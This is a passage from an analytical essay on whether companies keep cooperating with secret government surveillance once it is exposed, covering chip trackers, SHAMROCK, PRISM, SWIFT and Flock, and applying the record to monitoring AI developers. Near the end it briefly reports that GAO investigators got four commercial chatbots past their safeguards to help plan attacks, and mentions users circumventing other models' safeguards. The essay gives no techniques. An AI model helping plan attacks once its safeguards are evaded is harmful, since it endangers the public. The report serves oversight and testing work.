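Prosecutors have since made public little evidence that mentions trackers. In December 2025 a BIS agent, Christopher O'Neill, swore a complaint against Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman whom he accused of hiring people to cover the labels on Nvidia hardware with those of an apparently invented brand, "Sandkyan". O'Neill (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, relied on information about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse, an undercover agent's chats with workers there, group messages and shipping records, and mentioned no tracker. But he wrote that the affidavit left out some of what he knew, and an agent has good reason not to reveal a secret method if he can make a case without it. Gong has pleaded not guilty.

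Agents had stopped an earlier shipment from the same alleged smuggling ring in Atlanta in February 2025, according to The Wire China. How they knew about it is unclear.

The largest case involves Super Micro, one of the two manufacturers whose shipments Reuters' sources had mentioned. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and two other people over a scheme worth about $2.5 billion. The US Department of Justice alleges that they had a logistics company in Southeast Asia repack servers in unmarked boxes before sending them to China. Anyone who repacks a server will probably discover or throw away a tracker in the original packaging. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* describes how the smugglers also allegedly used a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off real products and put them on dummy servers to fool compliance officers.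 Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026).

*A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* (Jacobs) reports that Super Micro was not a defendant and said it was cooperating with the authorities. This is the closest thing to evidence of how a tracked manufacturer behaved after the disclosure, and it suggests that the company did not stop cooperating. The evidence is weak, because the company's shares had lost a third of their value in a day and its co-founder was facing trial, so it could hardly have said anything else.

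### The reaction in China

China's foreign ministry told Reuters that it was not aware of the trackers, but state media responded more angrily. Two days after the story, the news agency Xinhua wrote that the practice reflected the "instincts of a surveillance empire", according to Reuters' *China calls US 'surveillance empire' over chip shipment trackers* (2025). China Daily quoted Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese industry association, as saying that such behaviour only fuelled Chinese companies' distrust of American firms such as Nvidia.

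If Xiang was right, the trackers hurt companies that may have had no part in them. But Nvidia already had difficulties in China. In July the country's cyberspace regulator had summoned the company over suspected "backdoors" that would let someone control its chips remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. On 7 August China's foreign ministry objected to the charges against Geng and Yang, accusing the United States of using technology as a weapon (Xinhua's *China opposes US politicizing, weaponizing tech, trade issues* (2025)).

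On the day the tracker story appeared, a Reuters journalist asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about a separate matter (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks on August 13, 2025*, 2025). China had urged local companies to avoid the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the export rules.

A year later, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. American export limits and official discouragement in China could fully explain this. Any further loss due to the trackers would be too small, or too hard to separate from those effects, to measure.

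### From hidden trackers to location verification

The disclosure in August 2025 cannot have started the effort in Congress to locate chips with the manufacturers' knowledge and participation. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Representative Bill Foster was already planning a law on this in early May. Lawmakers introduced it that month as the Chip Security Act, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore the same idea.

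Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one popular method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds comes from a chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip is not in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be congested. The method still works after someone repacks the chip in an unmarked box, but only while the chip is connected.

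The bill would also accept weaker evidence, such as inspections and sworn statements from companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. In the Xinhua commentary *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, Zeng (2025) warned that the law might allow someone to disable chips remotely, but according to Infobae it would only allow someone to locate them.

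Nvidia long resisted tighter controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. That December the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course comply, but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. If Foster is right, Nvidia was more willing to discuss tracking in private than in public, which fits the idea that firms dislike being seen to help. Nvidia could also have kept quiet to avoid a costly legal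 duty.

A House committee approved the bill the same month. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill's supporters cited smuggling prosecutions and a finding that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had used restricted Nvidia chips. By early November the Senate had put the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

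Nvidia changed course during a scandal unrelated to the trackers. In November 2026 Huang briefly resigned after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected chip smuggling, and the company says it complies with export law. On 30 November, days before Huang was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would verify the location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

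The last congressional leader who had to approve the Chip Security Act agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill.

### How much help the government needed

Hidden trackers require little or no help from a manufacturer. The customs officers in Houston needed only a warrant and access to the crate, and agents today can install trackers the same way while a shipment is in transit. Even if Dell or Super Micro had refused all voluntary help after the story, the government could have kept placing trackers, perhaps with more effort. The first step of the cooperation argument, that the government needs the firm, is therefore doubtful here.

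Unlike hiding trackers in shipments, verifying a chip's location remotely relies on features that the chipmaker controls. Nvidia agreed to do more of it in public, fifteen months after the Reuters story and under the threat of a law that would compel it. Because of the delay and the legal pressure, Nvidia's agreement can't be counted as a response to the disclosure. But it does show that publicity about the trackers had not made chip tracking so unpopular with foreign buyers that Nvidia refused to be associated with it. Many of those buyers had few good alternatives to Nvidia's chips, much as banks had few alternatives to SWIFT.

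There seems to be no public evidence on whether agents still hide trackers in shipments, or whether any manufacturer has become less willing to let them. The case is also about export enforcement, and a tracker can reveal where a server is but nothing about the models its owner trains on it. A manufacturer can defend helping to catch smugglers more easily than an AI developer could defend secretly handing over information about its research or its users.

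## Why some firms withdrew and others stayed

Some exposed firms stopped supplying data within days, and others were still supplying it nine years later. The table compares the cases. Its row on call records after 2006 covers a period when the telephone companies were acting under secret court orders. Snowden's documents revealed those orders in June 2013, so the industry was exposed a second time, this time for collection that had legal backing.

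| Case | Legal basis | Secret from | How it became public | First response | Supply some years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British telegrams | Ministers' warrants | Public | Newspaper, 1967 | No refusal known | Legal power remained; scale unclear |
| Project SHAMROCK | Voluntary | Public | Press and Congress, 1975 | None; the government had already ended it | None known |
| Warrantless programme | Voluntary | Public | Newspaper, 2005 | Main suppliers continued; one wanted a court order | Continued under orders |
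| Call records after 2006 | Court orders | Public | Leak, 2013 | No refusal known | Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 |
| SWIFT | Subpoenas | Public | Newspapers, 2006 | Continued and defended the programme | Continued under a published agreement |
| JetBlue | Voluntary | Public | Campaigners and press, 2003 | Left a separate government test | Airlines supplied records under a 2004 order |
| Ticket clearing house (ARC) | Voluntary, paid | Public | Press, 2025 | Carried on for months, then ended sales | Too early to say |
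| PRISM | Directives | Public | Leak, 2013 | Continued; sued to publish figures; encrypted more | Continued, with many more targets |
| Google's and Yahoo's private links | None | The firms | Leak, 2013 | Encrypted the links | Unknown |
| Hemisphere | Voluntary, paid | Public | Records request and press, 2013 | Continued | Still running in late 2022 |
| Flock | Voluntary | Public and many customers | Television station and state audit, 2025 | Paused federal pilots | Other federal work within months |
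| Chip trackers | Unclear | Possibly the firms | News agency, 2025 | No visible change | Unknown |

In five of these cases, a firm could lawfully refuse and still had some cooperation to withdraw when the public found out. JetBlue, ARC and Flock withdrew, while the telephone companies in the warrantless programme and AT&T in Hemisphere stayed. In four other cases (the British telegrams, the later call records, SWIFT and PRISM), the law required firms to supply the data, and no firm is known to have stopped.

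All three withdrawals were among the five voluntary cases, but with only nine cases in total, this is weak evidence that legal compulsion decides whether a firm stays. If compulsion made no difference and the three withdrawals fell among the nine cases at random, all three would be voluntary about 12% of the time, because ten of the 84 ways to choose three cases from nine use only the five voluntary ones. Compulsion also cannot explain why two of the five voluntary suppliers stayed.

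### What legal scholars expected

Many scholars used to think that companies would generally help the government. Rozenshtein, in *Surveillance Intermediaries*, lists the reasons earlier writers gave: companies want to obey the law, they like to feel they are helping against a threat, they hope to please their regulators, and some have data to sell. Jon Michaels, a law professor, took this view in *All the President's Spies* (2008), an article on the "handshake" partnerships through which intelligence agencies informally obtained data after 2001. *Many Deaths of Privacy* (2009), a blog post on alliances between government and business, treats his account of the delivery company FedEx as typical.

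Rozenshtein thinks this view is incomplete. He calls companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook "surveillance intermediaries" because they stand between the government and people's data, and he argues that they now have the means and the motive to resist. His example is Apple's refusal in 2016 to help unlock a terrorist's iPhone, when almost half of Americans took the company's side. He suggests that if a telephone company had defied a similar order just after the 2001 attacks or at the height of the Cold War, Congress would have denounced it, customers would have boycotted it and it would soon have given in.

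That comparison shows that the cooperation argument assumes the public dislikes the help companies give, since disclosure harms a company for helping only if the public objects. When people are frightened or approve of the purpose, a company may have more to fear from a headline saying it refused than from one saying it helped. This may partly explain why the chip trackers caused so little trouble between the manufacturers and the government.

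Deeks, who sees companies as a check on secret operations, gives more weight to what companies expect. She argues that a company gains from a reputation for acting lawfully and may reasonably assume that its dealings with the government will become public one day, even if they are classified. If she is right, the prospect of exposure affects companies long before any newspaper story. She calls her conclusions tentative because unclassified evidence is hard to get.

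*Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, objects to asking whether companies generally help or resist, since the same company may do both. It attributes the differences to recent events, how a company's technology works, how the company makes money and which customers matter most to it. It uses Western Union as an example of change over time. Drawing on Michaels, it reports no sign that Western Union worked with the government in the decades after SHAMROCK, but says informal cooperation resumed after 2001.

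The example is weak evidence of how long a scandal affects a firm's behavior. The company that Church named in 1975 was Western Union International, which had been separate from Western Union since 1963. Western Union, which helped after 2001, was therefore not the company that had been through the scandal.

### Lawsuits and legal risk

Eoyang's *Beyond Privacy and Security* explains that, under the 1978 surveillance law, a company that helped the government without the necessary court order faced damages of $1,000, or $100 for each day of the violation, plus punitive damages. At the daily rate, a customer whose calls a company had handed over for a year could claim $36,500, and ten million such customers could claim $365 billion. A telephone company could therefore face claims far larger than anything the government paid it.

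The telephone company that asked for a court order in 2006 fits this explanation well. So does a warning that Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, gave lawmakers before Congress passed its temporary surveillance law in 2007. According to Eoyang, he said that because of the pending lawsuits companies "may not promptly cooperate without a court order". McConnell was asking for a power to compel them, so he had a reason to stress their reluctance. But he predicted only that they would want an order, and he was willing to accept a role for the secret court to get them one.

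Legal risk is a much worse predictor of which firms withdraw. The telephone companies faced the largest known claims in any of these cases and kept cooperating. ARC ended its programme when the visible pressure came from reporters and members of Congress, not from plaintiffs. A company that fears lawsuits can often ease that fear by getting better legal paperwork from the government, which has good reason to provide it if it wants the data.

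### Customers who pay and can leave

JetBlue and Flock both had angry customers who could go elsewhere, and they withdrew faster than any other firms. The PRISM companies also risked losing customers, but they kept supplying data because they had no lawful way to stop. *Cooperation or Resistance?* cites press reports that analysts predicted the Snowden disclosures would cost American technology companies between $35 billion and $180 billion. Nobody has shown that the losses were that large, but the companies clearly took the threat seriously and tried to win customers back with encryption and lawsuits.

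A firm's response also depends on which customers object. For thirteen years Google scanned the text of Gmail messages to choose advertisements, despite persistent complaints from individual users, who paid nothing for the service. In 2017 it announced that it would stop. Journalists and privacy advocates quoted in the Harvard chapter attributed the decision to unease among paying business customers. Although the example doesn't involve government surveillance, it helps explain several rows in the table.

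Many of Flock's paying customers objected to the border agency's searches. The paying customers of Hemisphere were the police who ran its searches, and those of SWIFT were banks that had no alternative to it.

ARC's withdrawal is harder to explain, because passengers did not pay it directly and could hardly avoid it. But its owners were airlines, and it may have withdrawn because they feared losing passengers, though neither ARC nor the airlines have said so.

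### Foreign law and the location of the data

European law interrupted the supply of SWIFT data in 2010, something American law alone had not done. The PRISM companies also had many European customers, but there is no sign that European objections stopped them from obeying American directives.

Firms responded differently partly because they stored data differently. In 2013 Microsoft refused to comply with an American search warrant for emails on a server in Ireland, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the warrant did not cover them. According to the Harvard chapter, Microsoft was unusually well placed to bring this case because it stored each customer's data in a centre near the customer, so its staff could easily tell which emails were abroad. Facebook and Google moved data around a worldwide network and would have found it awkward to follow a rule that depended on where data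 was stored.

SWIFT's decision to separate its European and American zones had a similar effect, whatever its purpose. When a company stores foreign customers' data abroad, foreign law may matter, though perhaps not for long. In 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled on Microsoft's case, Congress extended such warrants to data that American companies store abroad.

### Employees

There is little evidence that employees decided any of these cases. Google's security engineers were furious that the company's private links had been tapped, and Google encrypted the links, but its senior managers were also angry and had sped up the encryption work months earlier. Yahoo's head of security resigned because the chief executive had approved scanning customers' email, and nothing suggests that his departure changed her mind.

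Secrecy limits how many employees can object. Only two or three people in each telegraph company knew about SHAMROCK, so nobody else could oppose it. Once a program is disclosed, the whole staff can learn of it. Deeks sees signs that companies with classified contracts have become more willing to challenge the government, partly because their employees demand it. She also notes that some technology executives began their careers in intelligence and may feel loyal to their old agencies or trust them too much, which could make their companies less willing to challenge the government.

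### Deceived firms and deceived customers

Google's reaction to the tapping is the best example of a firm turning against a government for deceiving it. Dell and Super Micro may also not have known about the chip trackers, and neither complained publicly. The telegraph companies had more reason to complain than either, because the NSA had used their telegrams to spy on Americans without telling the companies. Three months after Church named it, Western Union International was still passing on the Attorney General's instructions to give Congress nothing.

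Customers' anger at a firm seems to matter more. JetBlue had broken its own privacy policy, and Flock had wrongly told police departments that the Department of Homeland Security had no access. Both withdrew within weeks. ARC, which had apparently kept silent about its sales but made no comparable promise, took months. A company that has broken a promise can't defend itself by arguing that the programme was lawful or useful, as SWIFT did, because its customers are complaining about the broken promise. But the evidence for this pattern comes from only two firms, and both also had customers who could leave, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

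### Government business

Dependence on government money seems to explain only some of the airlines' decisions. ATA, which flew many military charters, promised to cooperate. The other airlines had also recently taken federal aid, but most of them still refused to be seen volunteering passenger records.

Qwest's experience suggests that refusing can be expensive. According to Deeks, the company turned down the NSA even before the 2001 attacks, when the agency wanted access to its fibre-optic network without a court order. *Cooperation or Resistance?* repeats a claim, apparently Qwest's own, that the government cancelled contracts in retaliation for the company's refusal to help after the attacks. If the claim is true, Qwest refused despite its government business, and the cancellations could deter other firms from refusing.

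Governments can reward cooperation with information as well as contracts. Deeks notes that cooperative companies may get early threat warnings that uncooperative ones do not. Such favours are valuable to technology companies and almost impossible for outsiders to trace.

Flock depended on government customers more than any other firm in the table did. This dependence made it withdraw, because its local police customers disagreed with the federal agencies about how to use the cameras. Dependence on government customers predicts continued cooperation only when those customers want the same thing.

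### Orders and immunity

The airlines provide the best test of legal compulsion, because they resisted a request for passenger records and then obeyed an order for much the same data. The order was probably the main reason they complied, although by then the government had also dropped the screening system that passengers had objected to.

Legal obligation does not explain every case of cooperation. Nothing obliged AT&T to offer its Hemisphere search service, and the main suppliers to the warrantless programme kept handing over calls and emails for thirteen months after the newspaper story, without a court order or immunity.

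Immunity may make companies less likely to resist later programmes, as both its supporters and its opponents seem to have expected. According to Eoyang, supporters wanted companies to help more readily, while Representative Anna Eshoo and others opposed immunity because they thought companies would stop insisting on proper orders.

An order cannot force a company to stay in business. Tucker (2022), in *Effects of Government Surveillance on Competition*, describes Lavabit, a small email provider that advertised strong encryption and had Snowden as a customer. After he came forward, the FBI served the owner, Ladar Levison, with an order for data about Snowden's messages. Levison closed the service in August 2013. The order was secret, so exposure of his cooperation was not the cause, and few companies could afford to close as he did. But a firm whose only product is privacy may close rather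 than comply, even when the law requires it to comply.

Compulsion explains most of the firms that stayed, and paying customers who could leave explain two of the three withdrawals. Refining this explanation much further would be unwise because there are only five voluntary cases, while the seven possible causes, each either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways. With so many combinations, it would be easy to find a rule that fits all five firms but fails on a sixth.

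### What four compelled cases can show

The absence of withdrawals among the compelled cases sounds conclusive until one works out what it rules out. Suppose that each compelled case has the same probability *p* of ending in withdrawal after exposure, and that the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the others. The probability of seeing no withdrawal in four cases is then (1 − *p*)⁴. A 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

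(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

So four cases without a withdrawal are compatible with a true withdrawal rate as high as about 53%. If slightly more than half of all such cases ended in withdrawal, a researcher who drew four at random would still see none about one time in twenty. The bound falls slowly as cases accumulate:

| Independent cases, none with a withdrawal | 95% upper bound on the withdrawal rate |
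|---:|---:|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |

The voluntary cases are just as uninformative. Three withdrawals in five is 60%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 15% to 95%.

Even the 53% bound is too low, because the four cases are not independent. PRISM and the telephone companies' call records became public through the same leak, in the same week. Both programmes relied on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and the same secret court oversaw them. Anything that kept one group of companies cooperating, such as the fines the government had threatened Yahoo with, probably influenced the other. If the two count as one case, the bound rises to 63%. The British telegrams case is also doubtful, because nobody seems to have recorded how the companies behaved after the story. Excluding it as well leaves two cases and raises the bound to 78%.

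The nine PRISM companies did not make independent decisions. They received the same kind of directive under the same law, and each could see what the others were doing. Counting them separately would make twelve cases and lower the bound to 22%, but it would overstate the evidence.

Both voluntary cases in which suppliers stayed may owe a good deal to the habits of one company, AT&T. It ran Hemisphere. Leaked NSA documents also call it "highly collaborative" and show that it was helping within days of the start of the warrantless surveillance in October 2001, according to *Cooperation or Resistance?*. The Intercept's *History of US Surveillance Shows Need for New Limits* (2015) traces the carriers' cooperation back to the years just after the First World War, when the Black Chamber, a codebreaking office that preceded the NSA, got telegrams simply by asking.

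### Cases that never reach the record

The calculation also assumes that the known cases are a random sample, but they became known because someone leaked, sued, investigated or asked for records. If legally doubtful programmes leak more often, withdrawals will look more common than they are.

Other kinds of selection make withdrawals look rarer than they are. A firm that quietly stops cooperating may leave no trace, and firms have reasons to keep quiet. Deeks suggests that companies may keep their criticism private so that the government goes on sharing intelligence with them. If half of the compelled cases that end in withdrawal stayed out of the record and all the other compelled cases got in, a true withdrawal rate of 69% would appear as 53% among the known cases. The upper bound from four independent cases would then be 69% rather than 53%. The one-half figure is invented, and there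 is no evidence from which to estimate the real one.

Contracts can keep whole programmes secret. AEI, a Washington research institute, discusses the journalist Byron Tau's account of Locate X, a product that used location data from phone apps. The seller, Babel Street, had contracts that barred customers from mentioning the data in court records or using it as evidence. The firms most afraid of publicity have the strongest reason to insist on such terms. If the terms work, those firms don't appear in the table, which leaves only firms that minded publicity less. ARC and Hemisphere are publicly known because their secrecy rules failed.

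Officials control much of what is known about the rest. The NSA's reviewers wrote the best account of the warrantless programme and replaced the companies' names with letters. The number of PRISM targets comes from the intelligence agencies, and the claim that telephone companies hesitated comes from officials who wanted a new law. This doesn't make the evidence false, but a government that lost an important supplier would have good reason not to disclose it. The firms are not neutral sources either, as the airlines' false denials in 2003 showed.

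Changes in the law further obscure the effect of exposure. Between 2004 and 2010, new orders or agreements replaced voluntary or contested arrangements for airlines, telephone companies and SWIFT, in each case within about four years of the disclosure. A firm that was slowly deciding to withdraw may have lost that option before it acted.

A firm may also refuse to cooperate soon after an exposure for unrelated reasons. In January 2006, a month after the newspaper story about the warrantless programme, Google refused to give the Justice Department the search queries of millions of users. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas without objecting. Google may have been reacting to the surveillance scandal, but according to the Harvard chapter, it was also days away from launching a censored search engine in China. Many commentators thought it wanted to improve its reputation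 for protecting users before criticism of the launch began. The timing fits both explanations, and both may be partly true.

The largest gap concerns firms that never joined. Qwest refused, as did at least two of the unnamed companies the NSA approached after 2001. Qwest went on serving customers for years, so Tucker goes too far when she writes that, if the allegations in the lawsuits against the telephone companies were true, the government had in effect limited its citizens' choice of provider to companies that agreed to help. A milder version is plausible. If agencies return to companies that have helped before and avoid those that have refused, the firms that could be exposed will mostly be ones that can tolerate it.

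Suppose an agency approaches ten firms. Four refuse because they expect the programme to leak, six join, and one of the six leaves when it does leak. The public record would show one withdrawal among six suppliers, although the agency had lost five of the ten firms to exposure or the fear of it. Those who make the cooperation argument could fairly say that the record understates the problem. But permanent secrecy would have retained only the one firm that left. The other four did not believe the secrecy they were offered would last, and each new leak makes such firms harder to persuade.

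## What the record says about monitoring AI developers in secret

US officials can already test some of the most capable AI models before release, because their developers have openly agreed to it. There seems to be no public evidence of a covert US programme aimed at domestic AI developers, or of a detailed proposal for one. Applying the historical cases to AI developers therefore means predicting how firms would react to programmes that may not exist.

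The cases suggest that a developer would probably keep supplying information under a legal order, might stop volunteering it if customers objected, and would react worst to collection it hadn't known about. The government could lose more from that reaction than it did from Google's in 2013, because AI developers could legally end much of their current cooperation.

### What developers show the government now

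OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a testing centre in the Commerce Department examine their new models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later signed similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. AI Law Wiki (2026) dates the later agreements to 5 May 2026.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

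Under Trump's AI executive order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. Nondisclosure and intellectual-property rules protect what the developer hands over. The order does not authorise a mandatory licence, although an early draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

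The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline and briefed companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House would give the details only to companies taking part. It is unclear how much those companies shaped the framework. Fortune (2026) cited a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, but Semafor reported on the day of the briefing that the same companies had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be right if the final version differed much from the draft.

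Two days after the briefing, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described much of what the framework reportedly contains. The framework covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log all access, and the developer's own employees may face limits on using them.

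The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, among other things, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The testing centre has become more secretive too. In June officials told it to pause public reports on the models it reviewed, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre has since changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White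 House office. The centre has an annual budget of only $10 million and no permanent head, according to the Associated Press report in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that covers internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force and mainly concerns how the companies check themselves.

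All of this is confidential testing, not covert monitoring. The developers know what they hand over, and the public knows that the testing takes place but not its terms. An arrangement would be secret from the public, as SHAMROCK was, only if the government and the developers also hid its existence.

The government can still miss a good deal. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* points out that the 30-day review covers only models that a developer plans to release. Companies use their newest models internally first, and the institute estimates that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of anything the public had seen. Safe Superintelligence, founded by one of OpenAI's co-founders, has never released a model, so the government has no view of its work. Officials could read the order's provision on models "under development" to include internal ones, but it is unclear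 whether they do.

### What an open refusal cost Anthropic

AI developers can legally refuse to cooperate. Just Security argues that the administration could not have imposed a permit system without statutory authority, and the June order cites no statute. But Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that refusing the government can be very expensive.

The Defense Department has been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The company had tried to negotiate the terms for supplying AI for classified systems. The department labelled it a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its technology. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Anthropic sued to overturn the label, and the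 case was unresolved in June.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The ban covered the company's foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every user. The department lifted the controls on Fable, the public version, 18 days later. By then OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, as the government had requested. The Center for American Progress concluded that the voluntary programme was in practice a licensing system, as did the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

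The export controls are poor evidence that the government punishes firms for refusing. Officials imposed them after a demonstration that users could get around the models' safeguards, and even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic, accepts that the controls may have been legitimate. The supply-chain label is better evidence, but it came out of a dispute about selling a product, and nobody has reported that Anthropic refused a request for information about its models.

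Anthropic's next actions are more useful for judging the cooperation argument. It praised the June order as "an important step" while it was suing the Defense Department, and it attended the August briefing, where the companies agreed to the framework, according to Nolan. Anthropic thus kept cooperating with one part of the government during an open fight with another. It may believe in testing, or it may have felt it could not risk a second fight.

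Other developers have presumably noticed how the government treated Anthropic. If the press exposed a secret arrangement, a developer that wanted to leave would have to weigh its customers' anger against the risk of similar treatment. Qwest claimed it lost government contracts after refusing the NSA, but the label put on Anthropic also affects that company's dealings with private contractors. This risk makes withdrawal less likely than it was for JetBlue or Flock, and makes continued cooperation weaker evidence that a developer is willing.

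### The closest things to covert monitoring

Two recent examples come close to covert monitoring of developers. In the first, in spring 2026, Congress's investigators at the GAO secretly tested whether Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT would help someone plan an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators got past the safeguards of each one in less than 12 hours of testing, although some of the systems suspended their accounts.

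The GAO published its findings on 18 November. All four companies sent written responses describing their work on safeguards. Anthropic said the tests involved too few trials to be statistically significant, and the GAO agreed. OpenAI wanted to know which details of the plans had come from ChatGPT. Apparently none of the companies objected to the secrecy. But the investigators had only done what any customer could do, so the episode shows little about how a developer would react if an agency secretly read its internal research.

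The other example is a set of proposals from the America First Policy Institute, which considers it unacceptable for companies to keep their best models secret from the government. It suggests extending the voluntary review to internal models, having the president require access to them, or having developers report regularly on them to the NSA and other agencies. The reports could include test scores and the amount of computing power the models use. Under any of these options, developers would know what the government was getting. The institute wants much closer monitoring, and it evidently thinks officials can get it by asking for it or ordering it.

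The lack of evidence for a covert programme doesn't prove that none exists. SHAMROCK ran for thirty years before the public heard of it.

### Three possible designs

A government that wanted to monitor a developer without telling the public could get the information from the developer, from one of its suppliers, or without going through either. The table lists the cases that each design most resembles.

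| Source of the information | Who knows | Whose help the government needs | Closest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer and the government | The developer's | Warrantless programme and JetBlue if voluntary; PRISM if compelled |
| A cloud or chip supplier | The supplier and the government | The supplier's | Flock and ARC if voluntary; PRISM if compelled |
| Covert collection | Only the government | Neither firm's | The tapping of Google's and Yahoo's private links; possibly the chip trackers |

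### If the developer supplies the information

A developer might voluntarily agree to secretly send the NSA a monthly report on its internal models. The record is mixed on whether it would continue after being exposed, since three of the five exposed voluntary suppliers withdrew. The developer would have one advantage over JetBlue, because its customers already know that it works with the government on testing, and news that it shared somewhat more might not shock them.

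The company's public statements would matter a great deal, though. If it had told customers that officials saw only finished models, it would be in Flock's position, having to explain both the arrangement and a false assurance. Foreign governments and businesses might be especially hard to reassure, because they would learn that an American intelligence agency had been getting private reports on a system they relied on.

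A nervous developer would probably ask for a legal order, as a telephone company did in 2006. But at that time a secret court could already issue the order under FISA, without public debate. There seems to be no equivalent law for information about AI models, so Congress would have to pass one, and members could hardly debate it without revealing that the government wanted the information. The telegraph bill of 1948 had the same problem.

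### If a supplier reports on the developer

Developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which know how much each customer uses. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines whether the US Constitution would let the government make these companies report on their customers.

In January 2024, the Biden administration published a draft rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would have reported each customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule a year later. The proposal resembled secret monitoring of AI developers only in part, because it would not have covered American developers and the cloud companies' duty to report was public.

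Lu thinks the draft went further than other countries' rules, which mostly rely on the amount of computing power used. A cloud company can measure that itself. To judge what a model might be capable of, it would probably have to look at the customer's data, which it has promised not to do. Often it can't, because customers can keep their own encryption keys or use confidential computing, in which isolated hardware keeps data unreadable even to the cloud company during processing.

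The customer's main constitutional protection is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It restricts the government, not private companies, but Lu argues that a court may treat a cloud company as the government's agent if the company has no reason of its own to monitor customers' data. American courts give less protection to information that people hand to someone else. Lu thinks this could leave figures on computing use unprotected, but not encrypted content, because a customer who encrypts data has actively tried to keep it private. A customer might also have consented to monitoring in the terms of service, if those were clear and specific enough. A secret programme would struggle to meet that condition, because terms that clear would reveal it to the developer.

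The cloud company could make its own claim under the First Amendment, which protects it from having to speak for the government. Lu thinks the government can probably require the company to report routine figures such as processing power or training time. Requiring subjective judgements about a customer's model would be more legally doubtful, and an order to write decryption software would likely be compelled speech.

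Secrecy would only delay these arguments, because a developer cannot challenge a search it doesn't know about. Exposure would let both companies go to court, and if Lu is right, the government could lose everything except the usage figures.

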